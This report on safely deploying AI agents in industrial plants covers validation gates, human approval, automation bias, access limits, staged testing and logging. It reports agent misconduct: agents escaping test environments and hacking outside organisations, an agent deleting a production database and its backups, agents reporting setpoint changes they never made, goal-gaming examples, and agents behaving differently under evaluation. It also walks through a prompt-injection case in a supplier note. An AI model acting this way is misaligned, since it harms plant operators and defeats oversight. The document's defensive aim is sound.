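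The forecast must also be long enough. Both studies used 30 minutes, which suits a fast distillation column but not the Korean test chamber. The chamber has a three-hour time constant, so a setpoint change produces only about 15% of its final effect in the first half hour. A forecast would have to cover about nine hours to include 95% of the effect. The weather, the plant's workload and people's actions are harder to predict that far ahead. For slow equipment, small steps with a wait between them may be safer than a long forecast.

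### Missing limits

Even with a perfect twin, the gate needs a complete list of conditions to avoid. If the list for P-201 includes the pump's minimum flow but not the compressor's temperature, the forecast can show the compressor overheating and the gate will still accept the change. Luo and colleagues also had difficulty listing every limit for their commercial buildings.

*OperAItor* includes a small test of ADMIT's coverage. The researchers wrote one inadmissible proposal for each of the 20 scenarios, such as bypassing a protective function or opening an emergency vent without evidence. The checks blocked 12 of the 20 proposals. This is evidence that the checks can catch specific violations, but they missed eight proposals that their own designers consider inadmissible.

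Engineers could look for gaps in the gate's checks by replaying old incidents. They would give the gate the actions that led up to each incident, along with the plant's state at the time, and see whether it blocks them. They should also test it on actions that worked well, because a gate that blocks everything would pass the first test.

### Blocking too much

A gate that blocked every action would have left 18 stops in *OperAItor*, the same as having no agent. The number of blocked proposals is therefore a poor measure of safety. Many of ADMIT's rejections were for incomplete records or steps in the wrong order, and some of those actions may have been useful.

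The last two columns of the stops table show that adding a forecast to the fixed checks reduced the total number of stops only for Qwen, even though the forecast came from a perfect twin. For GPT-5 nano and Llama, it increased the total by two. This may be chance, but the rule for using the forecast was also strict.

The rule measures how far each variable is from its protective limit. For a variable $s$ with normal value $s_0$ and upper limit $L$, the margin is:

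$$m = \frac{L - s}{L - s_0}$$

The margin is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit. The gate rejects an action if the forecast crosses a limit, or if the smallest margin is more than 0.2 below what it would be with no action.

The column's normal pressure is 1.0 bar and its limit is 1.35 bar. Suppose the pressure would peak at 1.14 bar without the proposed action and at 1.23 bar with it. The margins are 0.60 and 0.34, so the gate rejects the action even though the pressure would stay well below the limit. Rejecting it makes sense if the action has little benefit, but less sense if it prevents a stop that would happen after the 30-minute forecast ends.

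### The option of doing nothing

Blocking an action is safe only if the plant is stable without it. Suppose a cooling fault will push the plant past a protective limit in 10 minutes, and the agent proposes an action that delays this to 25 minutes. ADMIT's forecast check would reject the action because the plant is still forecast to cross the limit. *OperAItor*'s twin-based gate compares each proposal with doing nothing and ranks a later stop above an earlier one, so it would rank the action higher. The extra 15 minutes might be enough for an operator to restore the cooling.

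When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, the twin-based gate accepted only 3% of first proposals as a full recovery. For many of the rest, a partial improvement was the best available choice. But a gate that accepts partial improvements depends more heavily on its twin's accuracy, because a small predicted benefit could easily be an error in the twin.

It makes sense to choose the default separately for each kind of action. If the gate blocks a change meant only to save energy, keeping the current setpoint does little harm. If it blocks P-201's lower speed, the bearing keeps wearing at the same rate, so the gate should also alert the planner that the problem remains and the proposed fix was blocked.

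## Human approval of agent recommendations

A validation gate applies only the limits that engineers have written down. A planner may know something those limits don't cover, such as that the standby pump repair is running late, so plants usually want a person to approve important actions as well. Approval adds little except delay unless that person can recognise a bad proposal and choose something different.

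### What an approver needs

| The approver needs | For the proposal to repair P-201 on day 11 | Without it, the approver |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Several minutes to look at the readings and the schedule | Reads only the summary |
| Independent information | Readings from both vibration sensors, straight from the historian | Compares the agent's account with itself |
| Competence | Experience of what a worn bearing looks like in the data | Can't recognise a wrong diagnosis |
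| Authority to refuse | Permission to reject the stop without asking a manager | Approves to avoid an argument |
| A workable alternative | A technician who can test the bearing with a handheld instrument | Has to accept the agent's plan or have no plan |

A record of approvals doesn't show whether the person approving read the recommendations or felt free to refuse them. If a planner has approved 100 drafts out of 100, the agent may be very good or the planner may have stopped reading. Formal permission to refuse doesn't always make people feel free to do so. Operators at the Yokkaichi chemical plant could switch off the AI at any time, yet some phoned to ask first.

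### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring algorithms, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which this bias can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice, such as a recommendation to replace P-201's healthy bearing. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the automation didn't flag it. Approval can prevent only commission errors, because a problem the agent overlooks produces no proposal to review.

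*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, cites an argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. If an agent is right 98 times out of 100, almost every check confirms its proposal, so a busy planner, even a diligent one, has little reason to keep checking.

Approvers may also lose situation awareness, their understanding of what the plant is doing and what will probably happen next. Operators who adjust the valves themselves maintain this understanding as they work. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz et al., 2025) describes how long periods of monitoring can leave operators out of touch with the process when the automation fails and they suddenly have to act.

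Lisanne Bainbridge argued in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that automation takes over routine work and leaves people with the unusual cases, for which they get less practice. CISA also warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need when an AI system fails. Few experiments could detect this gradual loss of skill, because control-room research relies mostly on simulations and short-lived errors, according to *Intelligent chemical production mode occupational health risk identification, assessment and intervention study*.

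Responsibility can also become unclear. A planner may approve a proposal because it passed the validation gate, while the gate's designers may have left out a limit because they expected the planner to check it. CISA recommends defining everyone's role clearly and regards humans as ultimately responsible for physical safety.

Telling people that they are responsible may not make them check more, though. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-supported hiring, the control group spent an average of 48 seconds on one set of detailed pages, compared with 55 seconds for people told that they were responsible and 74 seconds for people warned about system errors. The warned group spent less time on the less detailed pages. Times also varied so much within each group that the averages are weak evidence.

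### Experiments in a simulated control room

Amazu and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most of the 92 participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and the analysis covers 87 of the 92. The first group had only basic tools. The second also had alarm prioritisation, the third added on-screen procedures, and the fourth added an AI system that detected faults early, explained their possible consequences and listed the steps to recover.

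Each participant handled three faults. The table compares the group with AI advice to the group that had the same tools without it:

| Fault | Significant differences with AI advice |
|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, more accurate settings, better outcomes |
| Temperature control fails, with a flood of alarms | More alarms acknowledged, but no clear change in errors or outcomes |

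AI advice therefore helped least in the hardest case. Ordinary alarm prioritisation seemed to help more there, because fewer participants who had it let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. That result is less certain (p = 0.034), because one or two of the 31 comparisons between those two groups could reach this level by chance.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) covers 47 people on the same simulator. Those with AI advice reacted faster and reported a lower workload, but had lower situation awareness. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the AI's suggestion than at the written procedure. The plant's final condition, averaged over the three faults, was nearly the same in both groups. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

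*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) found that people with AI advice had smaller pupils than people without it, but no significant difference in pulse, skin temperature or sweating. It interprets the smaller pupils as a sign of lower mental load. The 2024 paper allows for another explanation, that people found the task less engaging, which would be a concern for someone who has to approve recommendations. The statistical analysis also appears to treat several measurements from the same person as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

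All three papers probably include many of the same participants, so they amount to roughly one experiment. They also focus on how people respond to good advice. The 2024 paper treats the AI's suggestions as optimal, and none of the three measures how often people rejected an incorrect suggestion.

There is even less evidence from working operators. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reports a pilot of a power-grid recommender with one participant. The method is still useful because it scores how far the grid ends up outside its operating limits. If a plant scored only whether operators agreed with the AI, it would count a correct refusal as a mistake.

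### When the advice is wrong

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested how industrial staff respond to wrong AI advice, though the task was product inspection. Workers on one shift at a Siemens factory had 35 minutes to label 200 images as faultless or defective, or about 10 seconds per image. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a heatmap marking where a defect might be.

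*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| People | Correct despite wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Siemens workers, prediction only | 86.4% |
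| Siemens workers, prediction and heatmap | 96.9% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestions were correct. More experienced radiologists were better at resisting incorrect suggestions, but even the most experienced group usually got those cases wrong.

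Both the factory workers and the radiologists could see the original image, so access to the evidence doesn't explain the gap, but the clarity of the evidence might. A product defect may be plain once someone looks at the right spot, while rating a mammogram takes judgment. Diagnosing P-201 from a vibration trend is probably more like rating a mammogram, so a plant shouldn't assume that its planners will match the Siemens workers.

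These experiments also contained many more errors than a useful agent should make. People who rarely see a wrong proposal may be even less alert to one.

There is less evidence about advice from language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians who used a language model showed automation bias even when its advice was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* says fluent text plausibly makes the bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

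### How many harmful proposals get through

Suppose that 2 in every 100 proposals are harmful. If $h$ is the number of harmful proposals and $c$ the share that a reviewer catches, the number that get through is:

$$h(1-c)$$

A reviewer who checks independent evidence and catches 80% lets 0.4 through. One who relies on the agent's explanation and catches 30% lets 1.4 through, three and a half times as many. These figures are illustrative, but the Siemens and radiologist results suggest that real catch rates could differ by at least this much.

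Reviewers can become less careful as an agent improves, which offsets part of the improvement. For example, if 2 in 100 of an agent's proposals are harmful and the reviewer catches 80% of those, 0.4 in 100 get through. If engineers reduce harmful proposals to 0.2 in 100 and the reviewer still catches 80%, only 0.04 get through. But if the reviewer becomes less careful and catches 30%, 0.14 get through, which is only about a threefold reduction even though the agent makes a tenth as many harmful proposals.

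Reviewers can also reject good proposals. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice that was right 75% of the time, participants overrode about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. If a plant's reviewers overrode the 100 proposals above at the same rates, they would reject about 27 good ones and stop 0.8 harmful ones on average. Their review would be worthwhile only if a harmful action did at least 35 times as much damage as rejecting a good one.

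Participants in that experiment would have done better by always following the AI. Even if every override of wrong advice led to the right answer, their accuracy would have been at most:

$$75 - 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9\%$$

Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. The experiment wasn't about industrial operations, and plant experts may be better at recognising bad advice. Still, adding a person to a decision doesn't automatically make it more accurate.

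### Approval as a workload

A person who has to approve 120 proposals in a 12-hour shift gets one every six minutes on average. EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to alarm systems, rates one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation as very likely to be acceptable and one every five minutes as manageable. The manageable rate allows 144 alarms per shift. If an approval takes as much attention as an alarm, 120 approvals leave room for only 24 alarms, or one every half hour.

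An approval probably requires more. In the earlier staff-time example, checking one of the agent's drafts took 15 minutes. At that rate, 120 approvals would take 30 hours, so the plant would need at least three reviewers on each shift. One reviewer could keep up only by spending less than six minutes on each proposal and doing nothing else.

Proposals also have to wait for one another. Suppose every review takes $s$ minutes, proposals arrive at random, and the reviewer is busy for a share $\rho$ of the shift. The average wait before a review starts is:

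$$W = \frac{\rho s}{2(1-\rho)}$$

With four-minute reviews, $\rho = 4/6$ and the average wait is four minutes, so a decision takes eight minutes on average. With five-minute reviews, the average wait rises to 12.5 minutes. In the *OperAItor* simulations, the fastest single fault stopped the plant in 6.9 minutes, so in both cases the average approval would arrive too late to prevent that shutdown. Faults also tend to cause several proposals at once, so waits are longest during faults.

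Many operators have little attention to spare. *Analysing the interactions and complexities of the operations in the production area* drew on observations and interviews on an offshore oil platform and found that control-room staff had a high mental load from handling several screens at once. CISA warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

### When a person's approval is worth the delay

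A person at the plant can notice things that aren't in the agent's data. In TechTarget's *Agentic industrial AI and the indispensable connected worker*, software executive Sundeep Ravande notes that an agent's knowledge graph may be wrong because staff entered information late or kept it on paper. The problem is real, though his company sells software for recording such work. A technician at P-201 may see that someone has already replaced its coupling, weeks before anyone updates the record.

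Approval also gives a named person a reason to understand the decision and a chance to stop it. According to CISA, human oversight also keeps people trained for emergencies. This benefit depends on the approver practicing a skill, such as diagnosing the pump, rather than just pressing "approve".

The main objections to human approval are that it delays urgent actions and becomes a formality for frequent ones. If a plant responds to a heavy load of recommendations by expecting faster approvals, humans still appear to be in control, but they no longer do most of the checking.

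Approval therefore makes the most sense for slow, expensive decisions with evidence that a person can inspect, such as opening P-201 on day 11, and the least for small setpoint changes every few minutes. For faults that develop too fast for a review, engineers can approve a specific response in advance, such as starting the standby pump when the main pump stops, which gives people time to discuss and test it.

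### Asking for the operator's judgment first

A planner who first sees the agent's diagnosis of "probable outer-ring wear" may look only for signs of wear. The software could instead show the readings, have the planner enter a probable cause, and only then show the agent's diagnosis. If the two differ, the planner has a reason to investigate.

Results from radiography suggest that having people make their own judgment before they see an AI's recommendation helps only partly. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted images before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). Some participants therefore abandoned correct judgments they had made independently. The study doesn't show how accurate they would have been if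 they had seen the feedback first.

Recording the first judgment also lets a plant measure reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's and uses two measures:

- **Over-reliance** is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
- **Under-reliance** is the share of cases with correct advice in which the person doesn't switch.

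A plant needs to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, because a reviewer who rejects every recommendation would show no over-reliance. It shouldn't replace these measurements with a survey about trust. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* reports that people who say they trust a system less don't consistently rely on it less.

Asking planners for their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation takes extra time, so it suits diagnoses better than routine paperwork. It also works only if planners can form a view from the readings, because someone who has to guess will probably drop the guess as soon as the agent disagrees.

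### Showing evidence and alternatives

Zhang (2025) argues in a doctoral thesis that people often can't work effectively with a finished recommendation, particularly a wrong one, because they had no part in producing it. Whether showing them more information helps depends on what the display adds.

The heatmaps at Siemens improved people's decisions both when the AI's predictions were correct and when they were wrong. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) found that similar highlights made people faster in a simulated chocolate factory, but the effect on errors depended heavily on the accuracy of the AI and its highlights. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer displays didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Compared with another display, one mostly made people more willing to agree, raising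 acceptance of correct advice from 67.8% to 77.4% but lowering rejection of wrong advice from 43.8% to 35.4%.

For P-201, a longer explanation from the agent would probably have the same effect. A plot of both vibration sensors and the bearing temperature, taken directly from the historian and marked with the date of the last cable test, would be more useful. If the agent had read P-210's data by mistake, the plot would show a different trend from the one in the agent's summary. Ordinary software should choose and label these plots, because an agent that picks its own evidence may leave out a reading that contradicts its recommendation.

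Showing alternatives can help a planner see that there is a choice, but it doesn't reliably help the planner notice a mistake. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested "Top-2" assistance, which apparently shows the AI's two leading answers, on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and participants still adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time.

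A useful set of alternatives includes an action that makes sense if the agent's diagnosis is wrong. For P-201, the options "replace the bearing on day 11" and "replace it on day 9" would both assume that the bearing is worn, so the agent could also suggest testing the sensor cable before reserving the part.

### Reviewing the riskiest proposals

A reviewer could check each proposal more carefully if there were fewer of them. A plant might let low-risk proposals go ahead once they pass the validation gate and send only the rest to a reviewer. If 20 out of 120 needed review, the reviewer would see one every 36 minutes on average.

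The benefit depends on how well the plant sorts the proposals. With 2 harmful proposals in 100, a shift has 2.4 on average. If one person reviews all 120 in a hurry and catches 30%, about 1.7 get through. If the person reviews only 20 and catches 80% of the harmful ones among them, the number that get through is:

$$2.4\,(1 - 0.8q)$$

Here $q$ is the share of harmful proposals that the sorting sends to the reviewer. At $q = 0.9$, about 0.7 harmful proposals get through, less than half as many as when the reviewer checks everything hurriedly. Selective review lets fewer through as long as $q$ is above 0.375. At $q = 0.25$, about 1.9 get through, and reviewing everything hurriedly would be safer.

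The plant should use fixed rules to sort proposals by risk, since an agent that misunderstands a fault may also underestimate the risk of its proposal. The rules should account for how far the effects extend, how quickly they appear and whether anyone can reverse them. Staff should also review a random sample of the low-risk proposals afterwards, because the plant can't estimate $q$ without one.

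### Test errors and manual practice

A plant could measure how often its reviewers catch bad proposals by occasionally inserting one that it knows is wrong. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of bags. For P-201, a test proposal might be based on another pump's vibration readings or on the false assumption that the standby pump is ready. Software must block the action even if the reviewer approves it, and immediately tell the reviewer that it was a test. The plant should pause these tests during a real disturbance.

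It takes many tests to measure one person. If the true catch rate is about 80%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points requires roughly:

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.1^2} \approx 61$$

With one test per shift and 15 shifts a month, this would take about four months. A plant could assess a whole team sooner by pooling its reviewers' results. It would be wise to use the results to improve the displays and workload before blaming individuals, because a low catch rate may simply mean that reviewers have two minutes for a check that takes ten.

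Tests also show reviewers more bad proposals than the agent produces by itself, which may keep them alert, although none of the control-room experiments tested this. If the test errors are obvious, reviewers could instead learn to recognise the tests. The test errors therefore need to resemble the agent's real mistakes and change as those mistakes change.

Operators who review an agent's proposals still need practice at running the plant. CISA recommends that teams keep their operating skills and learn to check AI outputs with other instruments or their own senses. In a simulator, operators could diagnose a fault with the agent switched off, choose a response and carry it out. Maintenance staff could diagnose faults without the agent, using recordings from machines that technicians later opened, and compare their diagnoses with what the technicians found. This practice matters most for rare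 jobs. If a tool such as Woodside's Startup Advisor guides every start-up, new operators may never do one without it unless the company schedules the practice.

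## Access limits, testing and fallback

A validation gate and a human reviewer can check only the actions that reach them. An agent that finds another way to access the equipment, such as an old password in a maintenance file, can bypass both. In 2026, several AI developers reported that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). A plant therefore has to limit what an agent can access, test it before giving it more authority, and be able to run without it.

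### Separate identities and narrow permissions

An agent needs its own identity on the plant's network, with its own keys or certificates. If P-201's agent logs in with a planner's account, the records can't show whether the agent or the planner reserved a bearing, and the security team can't block the agent without also blocking the planner. CISA recommends that logs identify AI systems separately from ordinary users and machines.

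Under the principle of least privilege, each identity has only the access its task requires. P-201's agent might be allowed to read vibration and temperature data for the site's pumps, search old work orders and save drafts, but not to release a work order or read production recipes.

Permissions also need to expire. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, recommends checking permission before every privileged action, because a check made only at start-up can go out of date. For high-impact actions, it recommends giving the agent credentials only when it needs them. For example, a plant could give the agent access to one pump's speed setpoint for a two-hour test and then revoke it. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* describes similar advice from the US National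 Security Agency (NSA) for whole plants, which is to keep verifying users, devices and communications even inside the network.

Broad permissions have already caused damage in office IT. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the production database and its backups. The chief executive claimed the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. This is one company's account, but it suggests that an identity with permission to change live records shouldn't be able to delete their backups.

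### Sending data out of the OT network

An agent that only gives advice doesn't need a connection into the OT network. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with partner agencies, recommends copying the historian to a separate network segment between OT and office IT, so that office systems query the copy. P-201's agent could read the vibration data from that copy and save its draft in the maintenance system without contacting a controller.

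Every connection starts inside the OT network, so the plant doesn't have to leave a port open for incoming ones. For high-risk sites, NCSC suggests a data diode, hardware that physically allows data to flow in only one direction, so a mistake in the software settings can't reverse the flow.

This design has some drawbacks. The copy may be several minutes old, so the agent needs to receive the time of each reading. It may also lack the detailed recordings needed to diagnose a bearing. Read-only access can also expose secrets. CISA warns that network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic are highly valuable to attackers and remain so for a long time.

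Letting an agent change setpoints is harder to fit into this design. NCSC advises that monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over OT equipment, and an agent that reads company email and writes setpoints would go against that advice. One compromise is a small program inside the OT network that collects approved requests from a queue outside the network, checks their format and passes them to the validation gate. The plant still has no standing inbound connection, but commands now enter from outside, so the program needs as much protection as a controller. It is safer for an operator to enter each accepted value by hand, as operators in Yokkaichi did for six months.

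Some firewalls can distinguish commands that read a value from commands that write one, so they can block a write even if someone has given the agent the wrong permission.

### Hostile text and combined permissions

Agents read manuals, tickets and messages written by many people. The language model receives this text along with the agent's instructions, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from information. Someone who can add text to a document the agent will read can therefore try to redirect the agent, a technique called prompt injection.

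Suppose a supplier's service note for P-201 contains normal advice about bearings and one sentence telling AI systems to close vibration alerts for this type of pump. A planner would probably ignore that sentence as strange, but an agent might follow it. Someone without an account at the plant could then get alerts closed just by writing the sentence into the note.

Security specialists call an agent a "confused deputy" when an outsider misuses its authority. In an example from ASD's ACSC, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then modifies contracts and approves payments with the agent's permissions. The actions appear under a trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate.

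The danger depends on which permissions the agent has together:

| What the agent can do | What hostile text in a message could cause |
|---|---|
| Read messages | A misleading summary |
| Read messages and plant drawings, and send email | Drawings leave the company |
| Read messages and edit work orders | A crew skips a necessary repair |
| Read messages and change setpoints | An outsider influences the pump's speed |

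Permissions that each seem reasonable to the team granting them may be unsafe in combination. Ten permissions make 45 pairs, so it is more practical to check whose text the agent reads and what it can change afterwards than to review every pair. The same check applies to agents that work together. If one agent reads supplier messages and another changes pump setpoints on its advice, hostile text in a message can affect the pump even though neither agent has both permissions.

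ASD's ACSC expects input filters to reduce such risks only partially. It also recommends using separate agents for reading and acting. The reading agent could be restricted to a few fixed fields, such as a part number and a delivery date. A date field cannot hold an instruction to close alerts, although it can still contain a false date.

### The two government documents on AI agents and OT

The principles that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 cover AI in OT, including predictive models, language models and agents. The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC is specifically about agents but was written for office IT, and it refers readers to the December document for governance in OT.

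| | December 2025 principles | May 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Cyberattacks, poor data, model drift, unexplained outputs, false alarms, lost skills, unreliable decisions | Excessive privileges, insecure design, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between components, unclear accountability |
| Authority | Limit active control without a human in the loop | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
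| Introduction | Test outside production first | Increase access and autonomy in phases |
| Failure | Return to conventional automation or manual operation | Stop and escalate when uncertain |

CISA is especially cautious about systems that directly influence control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Under this advice, an agent could draft P-201's work order, but it shouldn't decide whether a high-temperature trip is needed.

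ASD's ACSC warns that agents can behave unexpectedly, including by meeting a goal in a way nobody wanted. In its example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require restarts. A plant agent told to reduce alarms could similarly raise the alarm limits. The guidance therefore recommends that engineers, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

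Both documents also discuss whether an agent is necessary. CISA advises first checking whether an established technology meets the need. For a routine alert, that might be a fixed rule that drafts the work order. ASD's ACSC suggests that companies consider removing a low-value task altogether.

Neither document defines "low-risk" for a plant. A draft work order is easy to classify, but a 2% change in pump speed could be harmless one day and overheat a compressor on another. ASD's ACSC recommends classifying actions by their possible impact, likelihood and reversibility, and the plant's engineers would have to do this for each setpoint.

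All of this advice is voluntary. CISA says so, and NSA (2026) says only that organisations are "encouraged" to adopt the May guidance. The documents are based on expert judgement and don't report tests of how much their recommendations reduce accidents.

### Introducing an agent in stages

A plant can increase an agent's authority in five stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the stage can't show |
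|---|---|---|
| Replay | Processes past alerts as if they were new | How the plant would have responded to a different action |
| Simulation | Acts on a digital twin | Effects that the twin leaves out |
| Shadow running | Receives live data, but its proposals have no effect | What its proposals would have caused |
| Approved actions | Proposes actions for a person to accept or reject | How it would perform without review |
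| Bounded action | Acts alone within fixed limits | What would happen outside those limits |

When engineers replay a past alert to test the agent, they have to hide every record made after the alert. In a test on a bearing alert from last March, for example, the agent could copy the diagnosis from the technician's April repair note if it were able to read it.

Simulation lets engineers repeat rare or dangerous faults. CISA recommends starting with simple test equipment, which allows quick changes, and then using more realistic systems outside production. These can include hardware-in-the-loop setups, where a real controller runs a simulated process. An agent might work well with a perfect software model but fail when the controller rejects its commands or responds late.

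In shadow running, the software records what the agent would have done while operators run the plant as usual. Operators shouldn't see the proposals, because they may start to follow them and make the agent look more accurate than it is. The most useful cases are disagreements. If the agent would have slowed P-201 and the operator left its speed unchanged, an engineer can examine why, but can't observe what the lower speed would have done.

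The approved-action stage tests whether the agent's proposals work on real equipment. In the bounded-action stage, the agent can make changes from a short list without approval. Yokogawa went through similar stages in Yokkaichi before its software controlled the valves.

Before testing starts, the plant should write down the conditions an agent must meet to move to the next stage. Otherwise, a team under pressure may stop testing after a good week and move the agent to the next stage too early. The plant should also be able to reduce the agent's authority. ASD's ACSC recommends continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's access and when to reduce it after failures.

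### What a clean test record supports

Suppose an agent completes $n$ trials without a harmful action. If each trial has the same chance $p$ of harm and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Running 300 trials without harm supports a harm rate below 1%, and 3,000 supports a rate below 0.1%. If one trial is harmful, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so the plant would need about 475 trials to support a rate below 1%.

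Whether a 0.1% rate of harmful actions is low enough depends on how often the agent acts. That rate would mean about one harmful action every four days if the agent acts 240 times a day, and about one every 19 years if it acts once a week. The true rate could be much lower, but 3,000 trials without a harmful action are too few to show that.

An agent that takes one live action a day would need more than eight years to complete 3,000 trials. Most trials therefore have to come from replay and simulation, so the bound applies to the real plant only to the extent that test conditions resemble those in the plant.

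Repeated similar trials count for less because they tend to succeed or fail together. If engineers run each scenario $m$ times, a rough estimate of the equivalent number of independent trials is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Take 300 clean trials made up of 10 faults with 30 repeats each:

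| Similarity of repeats, $\rho$ | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much the agent's answers vary, but testing 30 new faults usually lowers the bound more than running an old one 30 more times.

A large set of trials can also contain too little evidence about rare conditions. If only 3 of the 300 trials are start-ups, the upper bound for start-ups alone is 63%. The plant could let the agent act during steady operation but only advise during start-ups until the plant has more evidence.

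Even a varied set of tests can be misleading. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so test cases should look like ordinary work. The plant also has to define which actions count as harmful before testing, because a team may otherwise excuse a bad result as an unusual case.

### Retesting after a change

Test results apply to a particular combination of language model, prompt, tools and permissions. A small change to any of them can have a large effect. Patel and colleagues more than halved GPT-4.1's completion rate by removing the worked examples from its instructions, and Rosenthal stopped the drift in the distillation study by adding one instruction.

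The plant should therefore record the exact version of each part, including the existing models that the agent calls. Changes to wrappers matter too, because if a new version reports vibration in inches per second instead of millimetres per second, the agent may treat a badly worn bearing as healthy. ASD's ACSC recommends evaluating agents under changes in tools, models and access, and keeping earlier versions so that the company can return to one that worked.

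Rerunning a fixed set of old test cases can quickly show whether a change has made something worse, but it doesn't provide new independent evidence, especially if engineers have adjusted the prompt until every case passes. After a failure and a repair, they need fresh cases to estimate the harm rate again.

Frequent updates limit how much evidence a plant can collect about each version of an agent. Suppose the agent handles 10 alerts a day and the supplier changes its language model every 90 days. Live running would provide only 900 trials per version. Even if the agent made no errors in those trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.33%. A plant that needs to show a lower failure rate could keep the same version for longer or test more in simulation. It could also give the agent less authority.

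Contracts can help with changes the plant doesn't control. CISA advises operators to require vendors to provide details of the AI in a product, notify them if the vendor discovers that the AI can give improper advice, and give them control over switching AI features off. It would also make sense to require notice before the vendor changes the model, so the plant can test the new version first.

New work orders and sensor readings arrive every day, so retesting the agent after each one would be impractical. Plant staff can treat these as ordinary inputs and monitor their effects. They should retest the agent when it gets new instructions, tools, permissions or kinds of document, because these change what it can do or who can influence it.

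### Logs and drift limits

A useful log lets an engineer reconstruct an action from start to finish. For a change to P-201's speed, the log would contain the readings, the software versions, each tool call, the gate's decision, the approver's name, the command and the speed measured afterwards. Ordinary software should record these events, rather than the agent, because Joo and Kim's agents sometimes reported setpoint changes they had never made.

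The agent must not be able to edit this record. ASD's ACSC recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports similar advice for defending against attackers who use agents, which is to collect logs on a separate platform protected against tampering.

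Long logs are difficult to read, so a plant also needs a few numbers to check regularly. These could include the existing model's prediction error, the share of proposals that the gate blocks, the number of failed tool calls and the share of drafts that planners reject. A statistical control chart can show when one of these numbers has changed by more than chance would explain. CISA's example of a predictive maintenance system uses the same method to find unusual predictions of equipment downtime.

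Suppose the gate normally blocks 10% of 100 proposals a week. The usual limits are three standard deviations on either side:

$$0.10 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100}} = 0.10 \pm 0.09$$

The plant would investigate if the gate blocked more than 19 proposals in a week, or if it blocked none, since the gate might have stopped working. One fault can produce many similar proposals, so some warnings will be false. Engineers could reduce false warnings by counting each fault once.

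People should review these numbers themselves. Johnson reports that US guidance for AI developers includes a warning against relying only on other AI systems to monitor a model.

### Stop conditions

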